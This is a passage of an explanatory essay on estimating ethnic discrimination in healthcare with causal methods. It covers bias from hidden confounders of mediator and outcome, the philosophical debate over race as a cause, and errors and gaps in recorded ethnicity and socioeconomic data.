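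If ethnicity were assigned at random at conception, it would be independent of everything that came before it, and comparing the two groups would give the total effect. Estimating the direct effect would still require comparing patients of equal severity. Patients of the same ethnicity would differ in severity for reasons that also affect their outcomes, and those reasons could bias the estimate if they were unobserved.

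Gender comes close to being randomised. Nabi and Shpitser describe it as randomised at conception and no longer consider confounding a concern for it. That is true of the total effect, at least in an unselected population. But they also show that the direct effect is unidentified when a hidden variable causes both the mediator and the outcome, and this holds even if the attribute is random. The résumé experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters choose the rest of the résumé as well as the name.

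### A neutral doctor who appears biased

An invented example shows the size of the error. A doctor gives each patient a priority score Y for a nurse's visit after discharge. The score depends on severity of illness, M, which is on the record, and on frailty, U, which the doctor sees at the bedside and nobody writes down. Frailty also makes illness more severe:

M = A + U + e
Y = 0.5M + 0.6U

Here e is the remaining noise in severity. U and e have mean zero and variance 1, and are independent of each other and of A. Ethnicity is therefore as good as randomly assigned, and there are no confounders Z to adjust for.

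The doctor ignores ethnicity, so the true direct effect is 0. Belonging to the minority raises severity by 1, which raises priority by 0.5, so the true indirect effect is 0.5. An analyst who has only A, M and Y would proceed as follows:

1. Regress M on A. U and e are independent of A, so the slope is 1, which is correct.
2. Regress Y on A and M. The regression has no access to U, but A and M together reveal M − A, which equals U + e. U accounts for half the variance of that sum, so the best linear guess of U is 0.5(M − A).
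3. Put this guess into the equation for Y. The fitted regression is 0.5M + 0.6 × 0.5(M − A) = 0.8M − 0.3A.
4. Read off the effects. The direct effect appears to be −0.3 and the indirect effect 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.
5. Check the total. The parts add up to −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. Substituting the equation for M into the one for Y gives Y = 0.5A + 1.1U + 0.5e, so regressing Y on A alone also gives 0.5, the true total effect.

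The analyst would report that the doctor gives minority patients 0.3 points less than equally ill majority patients. Comparing two patients with a severity of 2 shows where the 0.3 comes from.

| | Majority patient | Minority patient |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded severity, M | 2 | 2 |
| Severity due to ethnicity, A | 0 | 1 |
| Remaining severity, U + e | 2 | 1 |
| Best guess of frailty, U | 1 | 0.5 |
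| Expected priority, 0.5M + 0.6U | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Ethnicity accounts for part of the minority patient's severity, so frailty accounts for less of it. The majority patient's severity has no such explanation, so that patient is probably frailer, and the doctor responds to the frailty. Severity is a collider here, like hospital admission in the example of diabetes and broken hips.

Ignorability, whose failure caused the problem for counterfactual fairness, holds in this example. The total effect can therefore be estimated correctly, and errors arise only in dividing it into direct and indirect effects.

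A different hidden cause could conceal discrimination. Suppose U is a terminal illness that raises severity as before but lowers priority by 0.6 per unit, because a hospice takes over the patient's care. The estimated direct effect is then 0.3 too high. A doctor who lowers minority patients' priority by 0.3 points would appear neutral, and one who lowers it by 0.1 would appear to favour them by 0.2.

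More records would not help. Suppose a second doctor actually lowers minority patients' priority by 0.3 points, with Y = 0.8M − 0.3A + noise, where the noise has variance 0.18 and is independent of A and M. Severity is A plus noise of variance 2. For both doctors, severity has variance 2 within each ethnic group, priority has variance 1.46, and their covariance is 1.6. If all the noise is normally distributed, the two doctors' records have exactly the same distribution. Plečko and Bareinboim make the general point that when a mediator and the outcome share a hidden cause, the data can determine the total effect but not the indirect one.

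They also propose a statistical test for direct discrimination, which rejects fairness if the estimated direct effect differs reliably from zero. Applied to the neutral doctor, this test would become more likely to reject fairness as the database grew, and would be practically certain to do so with a million patients.

### Acting on the wrong split

Errors in separating direct, indirect and spurious effects matter because the sizes of these effects guide the choice of remedy. In one simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the gap between two groups was 0.352. Removing the direct effect would have reduced it to 0.277, removing the indirect effect to 0.306, and removing the spurious effect to 0.121. An organisation that misjudged which effect was largest could focus on the wrong one.

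It could also correct for discrimination that never happened. Chiappa and Gillam build a fair predictor by subtracting the unfair effect from each prediction. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the neutral doctor's scores and treats only the direct effect as unfair. Removing the apparent direct effect of −0.3 leaves a score of 0.8M. Minority patients then average 0.8 instead of the doctor's 0.5, while majority patients still average 0. If visits are scarce, some majority patients lose theirs because the model corrects for a bias the doctor did not have.

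Nabi and Shpitser applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They treated prior convictions as a fair mediator and estimated that being African-American rather than white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 through the direct path. Their diagram includes no hidden cause of both prior convictions and reoffending, though family breakdown in childhood could be one. If family breakdown raises both, and African-American defendants have more prior convictions because of their race, then 1.3 is probably too low, by the same arithmetic as in the neutral doctor example. A hidden cause of race and reoffending could bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

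Chiappa and Gillam suggest that when a confounder is unobserved, an analyst could still learn the necessary distributions by fitting a latent-variable model to the data. But in the case of the two doctors, both models fit the records equally well, so the answer would depend on the form the analyst chose for the latent variable, and a good fit would be no evidence for that choice.

Nabi and Shpitser are more cautious, and see three legitimate options. The best is to measure the hidden cause or a reliable proxy for it, which here would mean recording frailty. An analyst can also target a larger set of pathways whose combined effect is identified, but this limits discrimination only if the effects along all of them have the same sign. For the neutral doctor, the larger set would yield the total effect of 0.5, which does not measure how the doctor treats equally ill patients. Otherwise, the analyst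 can settle for a range of possible values, as Schröder and colleagues do, and as Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) do with a different method in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*.

Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the diagram until the effect becomes identifiable. They call this "redefining success", because the deleted arrows represented relationships the analyst believed were real. They would rather have no correction for now than one that leaves discrimination in place but is presented as fair.

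## Whether socioeconomic status is a cause, an effect or a part of ethnicity

The Dutch admissions study treated socioeconomic status (SES) as a mediator between migration background and hospital admission, while the intensive-care study by Plečko and colleagues treated it as a confounder. Both choices can be reasonable because SES can refer to different variables, such as the wealth of a patient's parents when the patient was born or the patient's own income at fifty. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* makes the general point that SES may act as a confounder or a mediator depending on when researchers measure it. Some philosophers and legal scholars reject both options and argue that social disadvantage is part of ethnicity. Most of this literature is American and discusses race.

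### Three ways to draw the diagram

A family's SES at a child's birth cannot be an effect of how people later treat the child. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) traces its association with race to a shared cause: historical processes such as slavery and the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation. Because of this history, black Americans are more likely to start life in poorer families, near worse schools. In the diagram, arrows run from history to both race and childhood SES, which in turn affects adult health. An analyst who wants the effect of race on health therefore has to adjust for childhood SES. The Standard Fairness Model allows for such a shared cause, but most of the counterfactual fairness models that Fawkes and colleagues reviewed do not.

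SES in adulthood is partly an effect of race. Jackson and VanderWeele give the example of schools that place black children in less demanding courses, with consequences that build up over the years. *Relative Roles* quotes two epidemiologists, Kaufman and Cooper, who go further, placing every measured social characteristic downstream of race because a person's race is fixed first. On this view, researchers must not adjust for SES when estimating the total effect of race, and must treat it as a mediator when estimating the direct effect.

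If disadvantage is part of ethnicity, a causal diagram should have no arrow between the two. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, for example, defines racial groups by their ancestry, appearance and position in a hierarchy of power. An analyst can still compare patients of equal SES from different groups, but cannot call the remaining gap the effect of ethnicity itself, because holding SES equal removes part of ethnicity from the comparison.

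An invented example shows how much the adjustment matters. For historical reasons, minority patients (A = 1) average one point more childhood disadvantage, C, than majority patients (A = 0). Adult disadvantage, D, and need for care, Y, follow

D = 0.5C + 0.4A + noise
Y = 0.3C + 0.5D + noise

The 0.4 stands for discrimination in schools and jobs. Within each group, C has variance 1 and the noise in D has variance 0.75, and nothing else connects the variables.

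| Variables in the regression besides ethnicity | Coefficient on ethnicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Childhood disadvantage | 0.20 |
| Childhood and adult disadvantage | 0 |
| Adult disadvantage only | 0.165 |

If childhood disadvantage and ethnicity share a historical cause, the total effect of ethnicity is 0.20, all of it through discrimination (0.4 × 0.5). If ethnicity itself caused the childhood disadvantage, the total effect would be 0.75. Health records seldom contain childhood SES, so the last regression is often the only one possible, and its coefficient is neither the total effect nor the direct effect. Adjusting for adult disadvantage blocks the effect of discrimination but removes only some of the difference in childhood disadvantage. Among patients with the same adult disadvantage, minority patients still average 0.55 points more childhood disadvantage, which adds 0.3 × 0.55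 = 0.165 to their need.

### The inequality that would remain

Epidemiologists often run such regressions and report the coefficient on race, which seems to describe what would happen if people's race changed. VanderWeele and Robinson proposed a different reading in 2014. In *Rejoinder* (2014), a reply to commentaries on their article, they explain that they wanted to interpret these regressions causally without imagining any intervention on race, and to show how the meaning of the coefficient changes when the analyst adjusts for early-life or later-life SES.

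Under their reading, the intervention changes SES. When the regression adjusts for childhood SES, the coefficient is the inequality that would remain if black people's childhood SES had the same distribution as white people's. In the invented example, equalising childhood disadvantage would reduce the gap in need from 0.75 to 0.20. When the regression also adjusts for adult SES, the coefficient is the inequality that would remain among people with the same childhood SES if their adult SES no longer differed by race. In the example, that would reduce the gap from 0.20 to zero.

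On this reading, the Dutch result is a forecast that the non-Western group's admission rate would be about 0.57 percentage points lower if the group had the same SES as Dutch patients of the same age and sex. The forecast does not require anyone to have had a different migration background, but it does assume that SES and admission have no hidden shared cause. The Dutch result was very sensitive to that assumption.

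### Moving the intervention to a changeable target

Jackson and VanderWeele point out that equalising a later characteristic, such as education, only among people with the same childhood SES would leave much of the gap between black and white people. Poor black children would get the educational results of poor white children, which are already low, and a larger share of black children are poor. Jackson and VanderWeele therefore estimate what would happen if the later characteristic had the same overall distribution in both groups while childhood SES stayed as unequal as before.

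In the invented example, the target is adult disadvantage, which averages 0.9 points higher in the minority. Each point adds 0.5 to need, so equalising adult disadvantage would reduce the gap in need by 0.45, from 0.75 to 0.30. None of the four regressions has 0.30 as its coefficient on ethnicity. Jackson and VanderWeele's formula combines three of them: one with no measure of SES, one with childhood SES, and one with both childhood SES and the target. In a linear model, this amounts to multiplying the target's effect on the outcome by the whole gap in the target.

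Jackson and VanderWeele applied the method to black and white men in a US survey that began in 1979. The economist Roland Fryer had earlier found that adjusting for scores on a military aptitude test shrank the racial gap in log wages by 72% and eliminated the gap in self-reported health. Fryer had not adjusted for childhood SES, so the test scores might have been a proxy for it. Jackson and VanderWeele added the mother's education, household income and poverty status, and estimated the gaps that would remain in 2006, when the men were in their early forties.

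| What the intervention equalises | Remaining gap in log wages | Remaining gap in health (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Childhood SES | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Test scores | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Childhood SES and test scores | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Years of education | −0.30 | −0.11 |

A gap of −0.41 in log wages means that black men earned roughly a third less. Equalising test scores would remove about two-thirds of this gap, compared with about a quarter for years of education, so a forecast needs a more specific target than "education". Most of the standard errors for the health results are 0.05 to 0.07, and the one for years of education is 0.22, so the data cannot show which intervention would improve health most.

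Jackson and VanderWeele say that their method can be used without deciding whether race is a cause. It does not require ignorability for race, because race only defines the groups being compared. But the effect of the target on the outcome must be unconfounded among people with the same race, childhood SES, age and gender. A hidden shared cause of test scores and health would violate this condition, just as a hidden shared cause of the mediator and the outcome invalidated the estimates of direct and indirect effects.

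In the invented example, an analyst without data on childhood disadvantage would attribute some of its effect to adult disadvantage. The analyst would then forecast that equalising adult disadvantage leaves a gap of 0.165, when the true figure is 0.30. In the wage data, omitting childhood SES happened to make little difference, changing the remaining gap only from −0.14 to −0.13. That is reassuring about the SES measures in the survey, but Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that the survey lacked others, such as parents' occupation. If a hidden factor accounted for half of the apparent effect of test scores on wages, equalising the scores would reduce the gap by about 0.14 instead of 0.27.

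Their simple formulas also fail if race or childhood SES affects a later confounder of the target. For instance, childhood poverty may determine which neighbourhood a teenager lives in, and the neighbourhood may affect both test scores and health. They provide more general formulas for this case, but these still require data on the neighbourhood.

### The argument for causal agnosticism

Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, argues that confounding is so severe for race that nobody need decide whether race is a cause at all. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

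1. When many unmeasured confounders could lie behind an apparent effect of A on Y, suspending judgement about whether A causes Y is reasonable.
2. Any apparent effect of race has many unmeasured confounders, whatever the outcome.
3. It is therefore reasonable to suspend judgement about whether race causes any outcome.

The conclusion is about what researchers can know, so it leaves open whether race is a cause. Tolbert bases the first premise on the standard requirement that the groups be comparable. Researchers cannot establish that they are comparable when many confounders are unmeasured.

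For the second premise, Tolbert relies on two problems that many statisticians would not call confounding. One is a failure of positivity, the requirement that P(A = a | X = x) be above zero for every group a and every combination x of the characteristics the analyst adjusts for. If everyone in one racial group were poor and everyone in another were rich, no data could separate the effect of race from that of SES. Tolbert cites India's caste system and the American South under slavery as extreme cases. Tolbert accepts that there are exceptions, such as affluent black neighbourhoods and poor white ones in the United States today, but argues that in some places they can be too rare to support a comparison.

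The other problem is ambiguity. Researchers once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, but one component (LDL) raises the risk and another (HDL) lowers it, so the effect of changing the total depends on which component changes. Tolbert argues that race similarly combines ancestry, wealth, skin colour, neighbourhood and much else. For instance, the category "Black" in a study of income includes recent Nigerian immigrants, many highly educated, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States. Researchers may be able to learn the effects of the components, but Tolbert does not count these as effects of race.

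One objection is that SES is an effect of race, so an analyst estimating the total effect of race should not adjust for it. Adjusting only for age and gender would not violate positivity, because each racial group includes people of every age and gender. Tolbert replies that SES also helps to create and maintain racial groups. On Haslanger's account, a group becomes a race when society places it in a hierarchy, so oppression, including poverty, is a cause of race as well as an effect. On this view, race and SES cause each other, and the objection fails because it assumes that influence runs only one way.

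The reply is more convincing for societies than for individual patients. The poverty of one generation may shape how people classify the next, but a patient's current income probably has little effect on the ethnicity in their record. A diagram that separates earlier generations from later ones has no loop, because family SES comes before ethnicity and adult SES comes after it. Analysts can also check positivity, whereas they cannot check that there are no hidden confounders. In the Dutch data, for instance, both groups included people with and without low SES. Tolbert's argument therefore gives good reason for caution where groups barely overlap or a category is very broad, but it does not show that every causal question about ethnicity is unanswerable.

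### The case against a separable cause

Other critics think that even complete data would not solve the problem, because the question itself is flawed. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to modularity, the assumption that an intervention can change one causal mechanism without changing the others. Every calculation of a direct or indirect effect depends on this assumption. For example, to change ethnicity while holding SES fixed, an analyst has to treat them as separate things that each keep their meaning when the other changes.

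Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of being Catholic on some outcome and adjusts for belief in the resurrection of Christ and attendance at Sunday Mass. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, rather than causes or effects of being Catholic, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule without causing it. They accept that an individual Catholic may skip Mass or doubt the Pope's infallibility. But if all Catholics switched to Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and there would be no reason to expect it to have the same effects. They make the same argument about sex and race, and propose diagrams of what makes up a social category as a basis for debating which treatment of its members is wrong.

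In Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu argues that the direct effect of race depends on which variables the analyst chooses to include in the diagram. Two researchers may agree that a racially segregated labour market lowers black workers' wages but classify that influence differently. It counts as indirect if they draw the worker's place in the market as a mediator, and as direct if they leave it out. In the invented example, after adjustment for childhood disadvantage, ethnicity has a direct effect of 0.20 on need in a diagram that omits adult disadvantage and none in a diagram of the same patients that includes it.

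Statisticians would accept this, since they define a direct effect relative to a list of mediators. Hu objects to treating that effect as the measure of discrimination, because an organisation could then make its measured discrimination disappear by adding mediators. Whether poverty should explain away an ethnic gap in care is a moral question, and analysts who choose a diagram commit to an answer without anyone having argued for it.

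Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what an algorithm is supposed to change when it changes someone's race. They consider three views:

- Essentialists regard race as a set of inherited biological features. A model could change these by themselves, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider the view scientifically outdated.
- Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change.
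- Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the concept then serves the fight against injustice and has no separate existence for a model to vary.

Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may be workable only on the essentialist view. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and answered that experiments can change a particular aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race either.

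Kasirzadeh and Smart also question what it means to hold everything else about a person fixed. For example, whether a woman called Nora would have got a loan had she not been Latina may depend on whether the imagined Nora keeps her income, her neighbourhood or her schooling, and there is no neutral rule for choosing which to keep. They do not propose banning such counterfactuals, partly because researchers consider some medical uses of race acceptable, such as in prostate cancer screening. Instead, they list questions for developers to answer in advance, including which theory of race they have adopted and what is lost when a model treats race as a variable.

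### The defence of counterfactual methods

Defenders of causal claims about race first dispute that a cause must be something people can manipulate. Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, calls sex a cause because other variables, such as height and hormone levels, respond to it, whether or not anyone could change a person's sex. Glymour and Spiegelman (2017), in *Evaluating public health interventions*, also discuss race, sex and obesity within a counterfactual framework, which they describe as a powerful tool for clarifying scientific questions and guiding public health analyses. This answers the claim that only manipulable things are causes, but leaves open Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the category has no fixed meaning apart from its supposed effects.

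A more practical defence is to specify what "race" means in a given study. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that an effect of race or ethnicity is easier to define when the variable stands for an experience of discrimination. Researchers can, for example, randomly assign a race to fictitious patients and observe how clinicians diagnose or treat them. Weinberger points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that these experiments change a signal of race, not race itself. They can still detect discrimination, although deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement. Critics Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) do not accept this defence, and in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* they extend their critique to studies of perceived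 race.

*On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) challenges the link between counterfactuals and biological essentialism. It argues that race can be manipulated on many constructivist views, which contradicts Kasirzadeh and Smart, who rule out constructivism. If a person belongs to a race because of how society classifies and treats them, then different treatment could have made them a member of another race. The paper regards an estimated effect of race as a possible starting point for finding mechanisms of racism that policies could address.

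Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid assuming modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals. In these, every equation stays the same, and a patient belongs to another group because earlier circumstances were different. Family history can then change along with ethnicity. But the analyst has to decide how far the imagined history may depart from the real one, and cannot determine this from health records.

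In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) agrees with much of the criticism but defends causal analysis. Woodward finds the claim that race causes poverty unclear because nobody knows how to assess the counterfactual behind it and it violates modularity. Woodward wants researchers to study the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage racial groups. For a hospital, this might mean estimating how much a shortage of interpreters reduces clinic visits among patients who do not speak the local language. This question is clear under any theory of ethnicity, and the hospital could act on the answer. A hidden confounder could still bias the estimate, for instance if the clinics without interpreters also had the longest waiting times and nobody recorded those times.

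## What health records leave out about ethnicity and socioeconomic status

Analysts who want to adjust for waiting times or childhood poverty usually have only the data that clinics and hospitals entered while treating patients. Even ethnicity, which every method so far takes as known, is often missing or wrong in these records. Socioeconomic status (SES) is mostly absent, so analysts tend to use an average for the patient's neighbourhood instead.

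### Missing ethnicity

In *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*, Andrews, Mathur and colleagues (2024) found that English general practices had recorded ethnicity for 78.2% of 25.1 million patients. Adding hospital data raised this to 92.5%. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* reports slightly higher figures for England as a whole, 83.3% and 93.9%.

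Gaps like these do more harm when they are more common in some groups of patients than in others. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to the answers that each patient's household had given the Census Bureau. Ethnicity was missing from the health records of 19.3% of the patients. The share was 17.7% for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. These differences can't be calculated from the health records alone, because they don't show which group a patient with no recorded ethnicity belongs to.

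Ethnicity also tends to be recorded more often for sicker patients. Andrews and colleagues found that it was at least four percentage points more complete for patients with dementia, diabetes, hypertension or a learning disability than for patients in general. Such patients see a doctor more often, which gives staff more chances to ask. Dean and Ruddle (2026), in *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, found the same pattern in 24.2 million visits to English emergency services. Overall, 14.91% of visits had no usable entry for ethnicity. This share was 17.17% for patients who came once in the year and 9.35% for those who came more than ten times. It was also higher for minor conditions (19.09%) than for very urgent ones (10.76%).

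Part of this pattern comes from where people go for treatment. Ethnicity was missing for 37.95% of visits to walk-in centres and minor injury units, compared with 11.36% at full emergency departments, and the treatment site was the best predictor of whether it was missing. The same records often lacked other data, especially the investigations and treatments a patient had received. An analyst who drops patients with no recorded ethnicity therefore keeps a sicker and better documented group than the one the hospital serves.

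### Disagreement with what people report

In *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) linked four National Health Service (NHS) data sources to the 2021 census of England, with up to 47.8 million people in each comparison. They checked how many people recorded in each ethnic group in the NHS data had chosen the same group in the census.

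| Group in the health record | Same group in the census |
|---|---|
| White British | At least 96% |
| Bangladeshi | At least 93% |
| Pakistani | At least 87% |
| Indian | At least 83% |
| Chinese | At least 80% |
| Black African, Black Caribbean | 70–86% |
| Mixed groups | At most 75% |
| Any other ethnic group | At most 25% |
| Other Black | At most 19% |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | At most 6% |

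Overall agreement ranged from 86.4% to 92.4% across sources, but these averages mostly reflect the White British majority. The Office for National Statistics found in 2024 that the Mixed, Other and Traveller groups had the lowest agreement across most social and demographic characteristics, so the problem affects different kinds of areas and patients.

Some of the disagreement comes from the lists of categories. English hospital data still use 16 groups from the 2001 census, with no code for Arab, Roma, or Gypsy or Irish Traveller patients. In the US data, Ouyang and colleagues found 125,350 patients with a single race in the health record and several in the census. About 86% of them attended large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients, which suggests they had no way to enter more than one race.

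Longer lists of categories also create errors. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in Michigan to describe their child using the categories in their own health system's software. The three systems offered 6, 17 and 49 options for race. Parents' answers exactly matched the record in 41% to 78% of cases, and merging the options into five or six broad groups raised agreement to between 79% and 88%. But broad groups can hide the people an analyst wants to study. In the system with 17 options, parents described 51 children as Middle Eastern or North African, and the record listed 33 of them as White.

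A patient's recorded ethnicity can also change between visits. Among patients with a recorded ethnicity, Andrews and colleagues found that 3.1% had at least one earlier entry in a different broad group from the latest one. The share was 1.1% among patients whose latest entry was White, 14.6% among those whose latest entry was Black and 32.2% among those whose latest entry was Mixed. According to Razieh and colleagues, when entries conflict, NHS England uses the most recent one and another government office uses the most common, so official statistics can count the same patient in different ethnic groups.

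Not every mismatch is a clerical error. Ouyang and colleagues do not treat the census as the truth, because people's answers vary there too. Of 270,230 people, 5.1% had different ethnicities in two Census Bureau surveys taken within a few years of each other. The right measure also depends on the causal question. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Beyond the Boxes, Part 5*, argue that researchers should choose the dimension of race that matters for the effect they are studying, such as skin pigment for a study of sunscreen and skin cancer. If the question is whether doctors treat minority patients differently, the ethnicity that a doctor perceives may matter more than the one the patient reports. NHS staff sometimes enter ethnicity without asking, but Razieh and colleagues point out that the record does not show which entries came from staff, so researchers cannot pick out the ones that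 might reflect this perception.

### What misclassified ethnicity does to an estimate

Suppose an analyst compares an outcome between patients recorded as minority and patients recorded as majority. Each recorded group contains some people from the other. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same true ethnicity, then

observed gap = true gap × (q₁ − q₀),

where q₁ is the share of patients recorded as minority who really are, and q₀ is the share of patients recorded as majority who are in fact minority. With perfect records q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0. Any error of this kind shrinks the gap.

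Figures reported by Freed and colleagues show how much recording errors can shrink a measured gap. In one health system, 188 of the 193 children recorded as Black were Black according to their parents, as were 77 of the other 1,344 children. The multiplier is 0.974 − 0.057 = 0.917, so a true gap of 10 percentage points between Black children and everyone else would appear as 9.2. In another system, 67 of the 86 children recorded as Hispanic were Hispanic according to their parents, as were 109 of the 782 recorded as non-Hispanic, excluding children whose parents did not answer. The multiplier there is 0.64, so a gap of 10 points would appear as 6.4.

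Errors in recorded ethnicity can be related to the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues compared the rate of type 2 diabetes among Pacific Islander and White patients. With ethnicity taken from health records, the Pacific Islander rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval that included zero. With ethnicity taken from the census, it was 5.5 points higher. Patients recorded as Pacific Islander in both sources had the highest rate, over 20%, while those recorded as Pacific Islander only in the health records lowered the group's average. Missing entries added to the discrepancy between the two estimates. White patients without a recorded ethnicity had a diabetes rate of just 7.1%, and the census data returned them to the White group, lowering that group's rate. Razieh and colleagues cite research on Scottish records in which misclassification had concealed a high risk of severe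 COVID-19 among Gypsy and Traveller patients.

Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts adds another error. Suppose ethnicity affects severity of illness, and severity is on the record. Among patients recorded as majority, those with severe illness are more likely to be misrecorded minority patients, so severity carries information about true ethnicity that the ethnicity field lacks. A regression therefore attributes some of the direct effect of ethnicity to severity, which makes the direct effect look smaller than it is and adds the difference to the indirect effect.

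When a patient's ethnicity is recorded wrongly, a counterfactually fair predictor can give that individual the wrong score. In the earlier example of the residual score, X − 1.3A, a minority patient with X = 1.9 scored 0.6. If the hospital has recorded that patient as majority, A is 0 and the score is 1.9.

### When imputation helps

Linking another data source is the simplest way to fill gaps in ethnicity data. *Leveraging primary care data to understand military veteran health in England* describes a study that cut missing entries from 15% to 7% by adding hospital data. However, linkage can reduce accuracy. Razieh and colleagues found that an NHS resource combining general practice and hospital entries agreed with the census no better than general practice data alone, and sometimes less well, because the hospital entries were less reliable.

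In multiple imputation, the analyst instead fits a statistical model of ethnicity to the complete records, draws several plausible values for each missing entry, repeats the analysis with each set of values and pools the results. This works if entries are missing at random, meaning that among patients with the same recorded data, the chance of a missing entry does not depend on ethnicity. That chance may depend on illness, provided that illness is recorded and included in the model. Imputation is then better than dropping incomplete records, which would leave too few healthy patients in the analysis.

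A hypothetical hospital with 800 White and 200 Asian patients shows what happens when the condition fails. If ethnicity is missing at the rates Ouyang and colleagues found, 17.7% for White patients and 35.2% for Asian patients, about 142 White and 70 Asian patients have no entry. Asian patients then make up 33% of those without an entry but 16% of those with one. A model with no other information would fill the gaps using the 16% and assign about half as many patients to the Asian group as it should. More information about each patient may correct this. If the difference in missingness arises because Asian patients attend clinics that rarely ask anyone their ethnicity, a model that includes the clinic will account for it, so Dean and Ruddle's finding that site matters most is encouraging. But if Asian patients are less likely to have an entry than White patients at the same clinic with the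 same illnesses, the imputed values will still be wrong.

US researchers often estimate ethnicity from surname and address. Ouyang and colleagues note that the Census Bureau's surname tables still combine Asian people with Pacific Islanders, so researchers cannot use these estimates to find a problem specific to either group. Using the address also makes errors in ethnicity depend on neighbourhood, which is the usual stand-in for socioeconomic status. For example, a White patient in a mostly Black neighbourhood is more likely to be classed as Black than a White patient elsewhere.

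All of these methods assume that the existing entries are right. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* compares the US military's health records with questionnaires from 6,009 people. About 63% of service members' dependants had no race or ethnicity entry in the records. Among dependants recorded as White, 88% described themselves as White, so a model would have had fairly reliable entries to learn from for that group. But only 3% of serving and retired personnel recorded as "Other" described themselves that way. Imputation based on those entries would spread the error to more patients.

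### Social circumstances in the record

*Interrelationship Between Socioeconomic Status, Depression, and Neuropathy in People with Diabetes*, a 2026 British clinical study, used averages for each patient's postcode in place of individual data on income, education and occupation, which clinical datasets do not routinely include. In the intensive-care study by Plečko and colleagues, the Australian data included a measure of socioeconomic status, but the US data, from a large Boston hospital, did not.

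American hospitals can record social problems, such as those with housing, employment or education, using diagnosis codes called Z codes, but they seldom do. Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025), in *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined hospital admissions of 7.07 million people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Only 2.1% of these patients had a Z code. Even among those with incomes low enough for full Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people, only 3.7% had one.

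The few existing codes are unevenly spread. Within the same hospital, 2.8% of the patients with the least serious combination of illnesses had a code, compared with 1.5% of those with the most serious. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that staff treating very sick patients concentrate on the medical problems. Patients with at least two admissions in the previous year were more likely to have a code than patients with none (2.6% against 1.8%). Among mental health and disability admissions, 19.2% had a code.

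As a result, social hardship can look protective. Among patients with a Z code, 4.2% died within 30 days of leaving hospital, compared with 5.1% of those without one. Most of this difference disappeared after adjustment for age, since younger patients are more likely to have a code. After further adjustment for sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, patients with a code were 0.2 percentage points more likely to die. An analyst who used Z codes to adjust for deprivation would also be adjusting for youth, psychiatric illness and frequent hospital use. *Physician explanation of Z-coded homelessness in medicaid claims* reports that earlier research found the code for homelessness neither sensitive nor specific, meaning that many homeless patients lack it and some patients who have it are not homeless.

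### How well area indices describe individuals

For socioeconomic status, most health studies rely on an area deprivation index, a score that combines statistics such as income, unemployment and education for the residents of a small area. Researchers can assign a score to any record with an address. The English version, the Index of Multiple Deprivation, also covers health, crime and access to amenities.

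Skarda, Cookson and Gilbert (2024), in *Does household income predict health and educational outcomes in childhood*, compared this index of area deprivation with household income for 15,367 children born in the UK between 2000 and 2002. They sorted the children into fifths by each measure. Only 29% fell into the same fifth on both, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Of the poorest fifth by income, 52% lived in the most deprived fifth of areas and 23% lived in areas of middling or low deprivation. Within every fifth of areas, children from poorer households were more likely to smoke and to do badly at school by the age of 17. Among the poorest children, 61.9% did badly at school in both the most and the least deprived areas.

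US studies also find that area-based indices are weak proxies for a patient's own social circumstances. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, linked primary care patients to their own survey answers on education, poverty and occupation. These answers had correlations of 0.11 to 0.33 with the area indices. In the Bronx, according to *Understanding individual health-related social needs*, two common indices detected about 54% of patients with a social need and correctly classified about 83% of those without one. *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* reports minimal differences in three indices between patients with and without social risks, in data on 1.33 million patients.

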